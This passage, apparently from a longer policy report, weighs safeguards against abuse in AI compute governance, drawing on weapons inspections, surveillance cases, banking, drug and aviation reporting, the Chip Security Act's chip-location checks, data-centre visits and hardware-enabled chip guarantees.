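As far as anyone knows, Hans Blix kept refusing to pass UNMOVIC's intelligence to governments, even while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and would have valued what his inspectors saw. This was a severe test of the safeguard, but a short one. The refusal might have deprived him of good tips, though most of the tips he did get were poor.

Managed access has a much longer record and has held at factories, where no chemical weapons inspector is publicly known to have leaked a company's secrets. But an inspector at a plastics factory is rarely under pressure to steal anything. A challenge inspection of a military base would be a harder test, because the host has real secrets and the accuser has real suspicions. No state has ever requested one, so managed access remains untested at bases.

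### Investigations, training and end dates

Outside investigators mostly found abuse after it had happened, but some found it much sooner than others. Regular audits seem to be more useful than relying on occasional scandals. The Commerce Department's security unit ran for about fifteen years before whistleblowers' disclosures led to its closure. Western Australia's auditors learned of the police requests within about four months of the app's launch because they were already routinely checking the software.

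Donor pressure had a narrower effect, helping individual cases in the DRC without changing the rules for rangers.

Training and codes of conduct have the weakest record. There is no evidence that training changed what Salonga's rangers did. The CIA's promise not to use vaccination programmes in its operations is untested, because no outsider can check whether the agency has kept it.

End dates worked when the emergency visibly ended. Singapore closed its tracing system, and Israel let its phone tracking lapse. But Britain's power to detain foreign terrorist suspects came up for renewal while the threat continued, and the renewal got little debate. Fear of dangerous AI could last for decades, so an end date for compute controls would probably prompt little debate too. A public report on what the controls had achieved, due before each vote, would at least give legislators something specific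 to debate.

### The guardrails proposed by Sastry and colleagues

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails for compute governance:

1. Leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not for AI. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.
2. Use methods that protect privacy. Ideally a regulator would receive a single bit of information, a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules. Arms control has a similar idea in "information barriers", which confirm facts about a warhead while keeping its other secrets.
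3. Impose controls in advance only where the harm would be too great for anyone to compensate afterwards.
4. Review the thresholds and the list of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Limit by statute what regulators may ask for and from whom, and add whistleblower protection, internal inspectors, public reports and court review.

The second guardrail has the best support from past cases. The first may not last, because developers might one day train models on many linked gaming chips, as Sastry and colleagues warn. The fourth is weaker than an end date, because a regulator that reviews its own powers can keep them.

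Sastry and colleagues recommend restricting access to sensitive information, but their list of safeguards doesn't include criminal penalties for using that information for another purpose or a barrier between the regulator and intelligence agencies. They say the list is not exhaustive, and the SafeWA and UNSCOM cases are good reasons to add both.

### Lessons from banking, medicines and aviation

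These guardrails suit a small number of large training runs. *Beyond Training* looks for ways to govern inference, where providers handle huge numbers of small requests. It finds arms control a poor model for this and draws on three other kinds of monitoring instead.

Banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, under rules that more than 200 jurisdictions have adopted over thirty years. *Beyond Training* concludes that such checks are feasible on a large scale, that regulators should adjust reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in law, and that evaders will move abroad unless countries coordinate.

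Drug regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. The lesson for AI is to monitor the product as people use it. The regulator can run the reporting system itself, which makes it harder for a company to hide reports of harm. The system has to pick out a few severe cases from many minor ones.

Aviation separates reporting from blame, and it keeps crash investigators separate from both the airlines and the regulator. Thomas Butler's prosecution after he reported missing plague vials supports separating reporting from blame. An AI company has a reason to delay an incident report if it expects the report to be used as evidence against it. Protecting reports from such use may let some careless companies escape punishment.

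*Beyond Training* regards banking as the closest match of the three. It is also the most intrusive, because banks must screen ordinary customers' payments, while reports of side effects and near misses start with something going wrong. Banks also have a reason to drop customers who merely look risky. *Beyond Training* acknowledges that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Regulators could reasonably start with incident reports and turn to screening only if the reports proved inadequate.

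### Location data under the Chip Security Act

For exported chips, the nearest equivalent to never collecting the data is a check that uses signal timing to measure only distance. IAPS rates signal timing as highly effective and "not invasive", and on-site inspection as equally effective but "invasive". However, signal timing reveals little about chips that are still in transit or in a warehouse.

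Congress has narrowed the Chip Security Act while working on it. The original Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required the commerce secretary to study extra mechanisms that would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the secretary considered appropriate. The study had to cover ways to verify what chips were computing and ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The stated purpose was so broad that almost no use of the data would have counted as function creep.

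A later version dropped that phrase and both of those methods. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. The text, set out in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers only chips for data centres, excludes chips inside the United States, and requires the secretary to consult the public on the rules.

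The amendment still lacks an end date and a specific ban on using location data for other purposes, and it adopts the export control law's exemption from ordinary court review. The secretary may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it.

Supporters also cite the amendment's clause on kill switches, which is weaker than a ban. It states that nothing in the section directs the secretary to require a kill switch, and a separate clause leaves the secretary's other enforcement powers intact.

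Rehman wants Congress to make the location record compulsory, partly because it could have a second use later, helping to verify an AI treaty. That may be a good idea, but Congress should name treaty verification in the law as a permitted purpose. A clause on the Australian model would list the permitted uses, make all others a crime and override any general power to demand the data.

Regulators should also publish how often the checks are wrong. Suppose a million chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. A check that catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. An official who didn't know this might treat every alarm as proof and cut off an honest buyer. The June amendment requires reports to Congress on how reliable the mechanisms are, but it doesn't require a regular count of false alarms.

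In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate the chance of detecting tampering under one of their own proposals. If inspectors tested one in every 1,000 finished chips at random, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

### Visits to data centres

The American law on chemical inspections is a ready model for visits to data centres in the United States. Inspectors would need the owner's consent or a warrant, and a visit based on suspicion would require stronger grounds than a routine one. New York's reporting law raises few of these issues because it relies on reports from companies. Dario Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside companies, so it would need clear rules on what they may copy and whom they may tell.

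Most chip smuggling happens abroad, where an American judge can't authorise a search, so limits on searches there would have to come from the export licence and the host country's law.

Managed access would let the owner hide customers' names and the models, but not the servers. IAPS advises inspectors to check that equipment works and that its labels are genuine, because of the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Inspectors should also check who is showing them round, since prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

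IAPS suggests that accredited private auditors could make many of these visits, since the Bureau of Industry and Security is short of staff. No accreditation system exists yet. Auditors cannot arrest anyone, which is an advantage, but an auditor paid by the exporter has a reason to inspect less thoroughly.

### Verification without force

The chemical weapons inspectors can report a violation but can't order a punishment. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement for AI, which they call a verification-based agreement. Chips would produce proof that a country was keeping the rules but would have no built-in way to stop a computation. If a country cheated or refused to provide proof, other governments would decide how to respond.

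Aarne and Petrie argue that having chips report information would add little to governments' power, because a chip's user would always know what it was reporting and could refuse an illegal demand. But the right to refuse may be of little use to a company that needs a licence to operate. A verifier without force also can't make a country like Assad's Syria comply, or restrain governments that have force, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed.

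The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues does not separate monitoring from enforcement. Its council would oversee the monitoring and could also have chips switched off remotely. The draft exempts small clusters and puts a time limit on emergency changes, but it sets no time limit on the halt itself. The export rule of November 2026 also exempts small clusters and leaves monitoring and punishment with the same bureau.

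Aarne and Petrie suggest two limits for agreements in which chips enforce the rules. Several countries would have to sign any change, and chips in small clusters could always run anything. They acknowledge that, under the first limit, a country that had secretly learned to bypass the rules could veto the repair and be the only one not bound by them.

### Making smuggled chips worth less

It isn't known whether dehorning led rangers to shoot fewer people, but removing the motive for a crime should leave armed guards with less to do.

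Legal sales also cut smugglers' profits, as President Trump's decision to allow H200s into China may do, but they partly defeat the purpose of the controls. A milder approach is to reward buyers who accept checks. The June amendment calls for the commerce secretary to recommend where export controls could be relaxed for chips with security mechanisms. Relaxing those controls would help honest buyers more than it would hurt smugglers.

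The closest match to dehorning would be a chip that stops working once someone smuggles it, since few people would pay much for it. Such a chip would reduce the need for raids and prosecutions, but it would have the remote shut-off that Nvidia's customers fear. Unlike dehorning, the shut-off would create a new power to coerce, because a government that can disable smuggled chips could also disable those of a company or country it dislikes.

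As a partial answer, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could need a regularly renewed licence, which any one of several major governments could grant. The United States could not then shut down a Malaysian data centre on its own, but it also could not disable a smuggled chip that China was willing to license.
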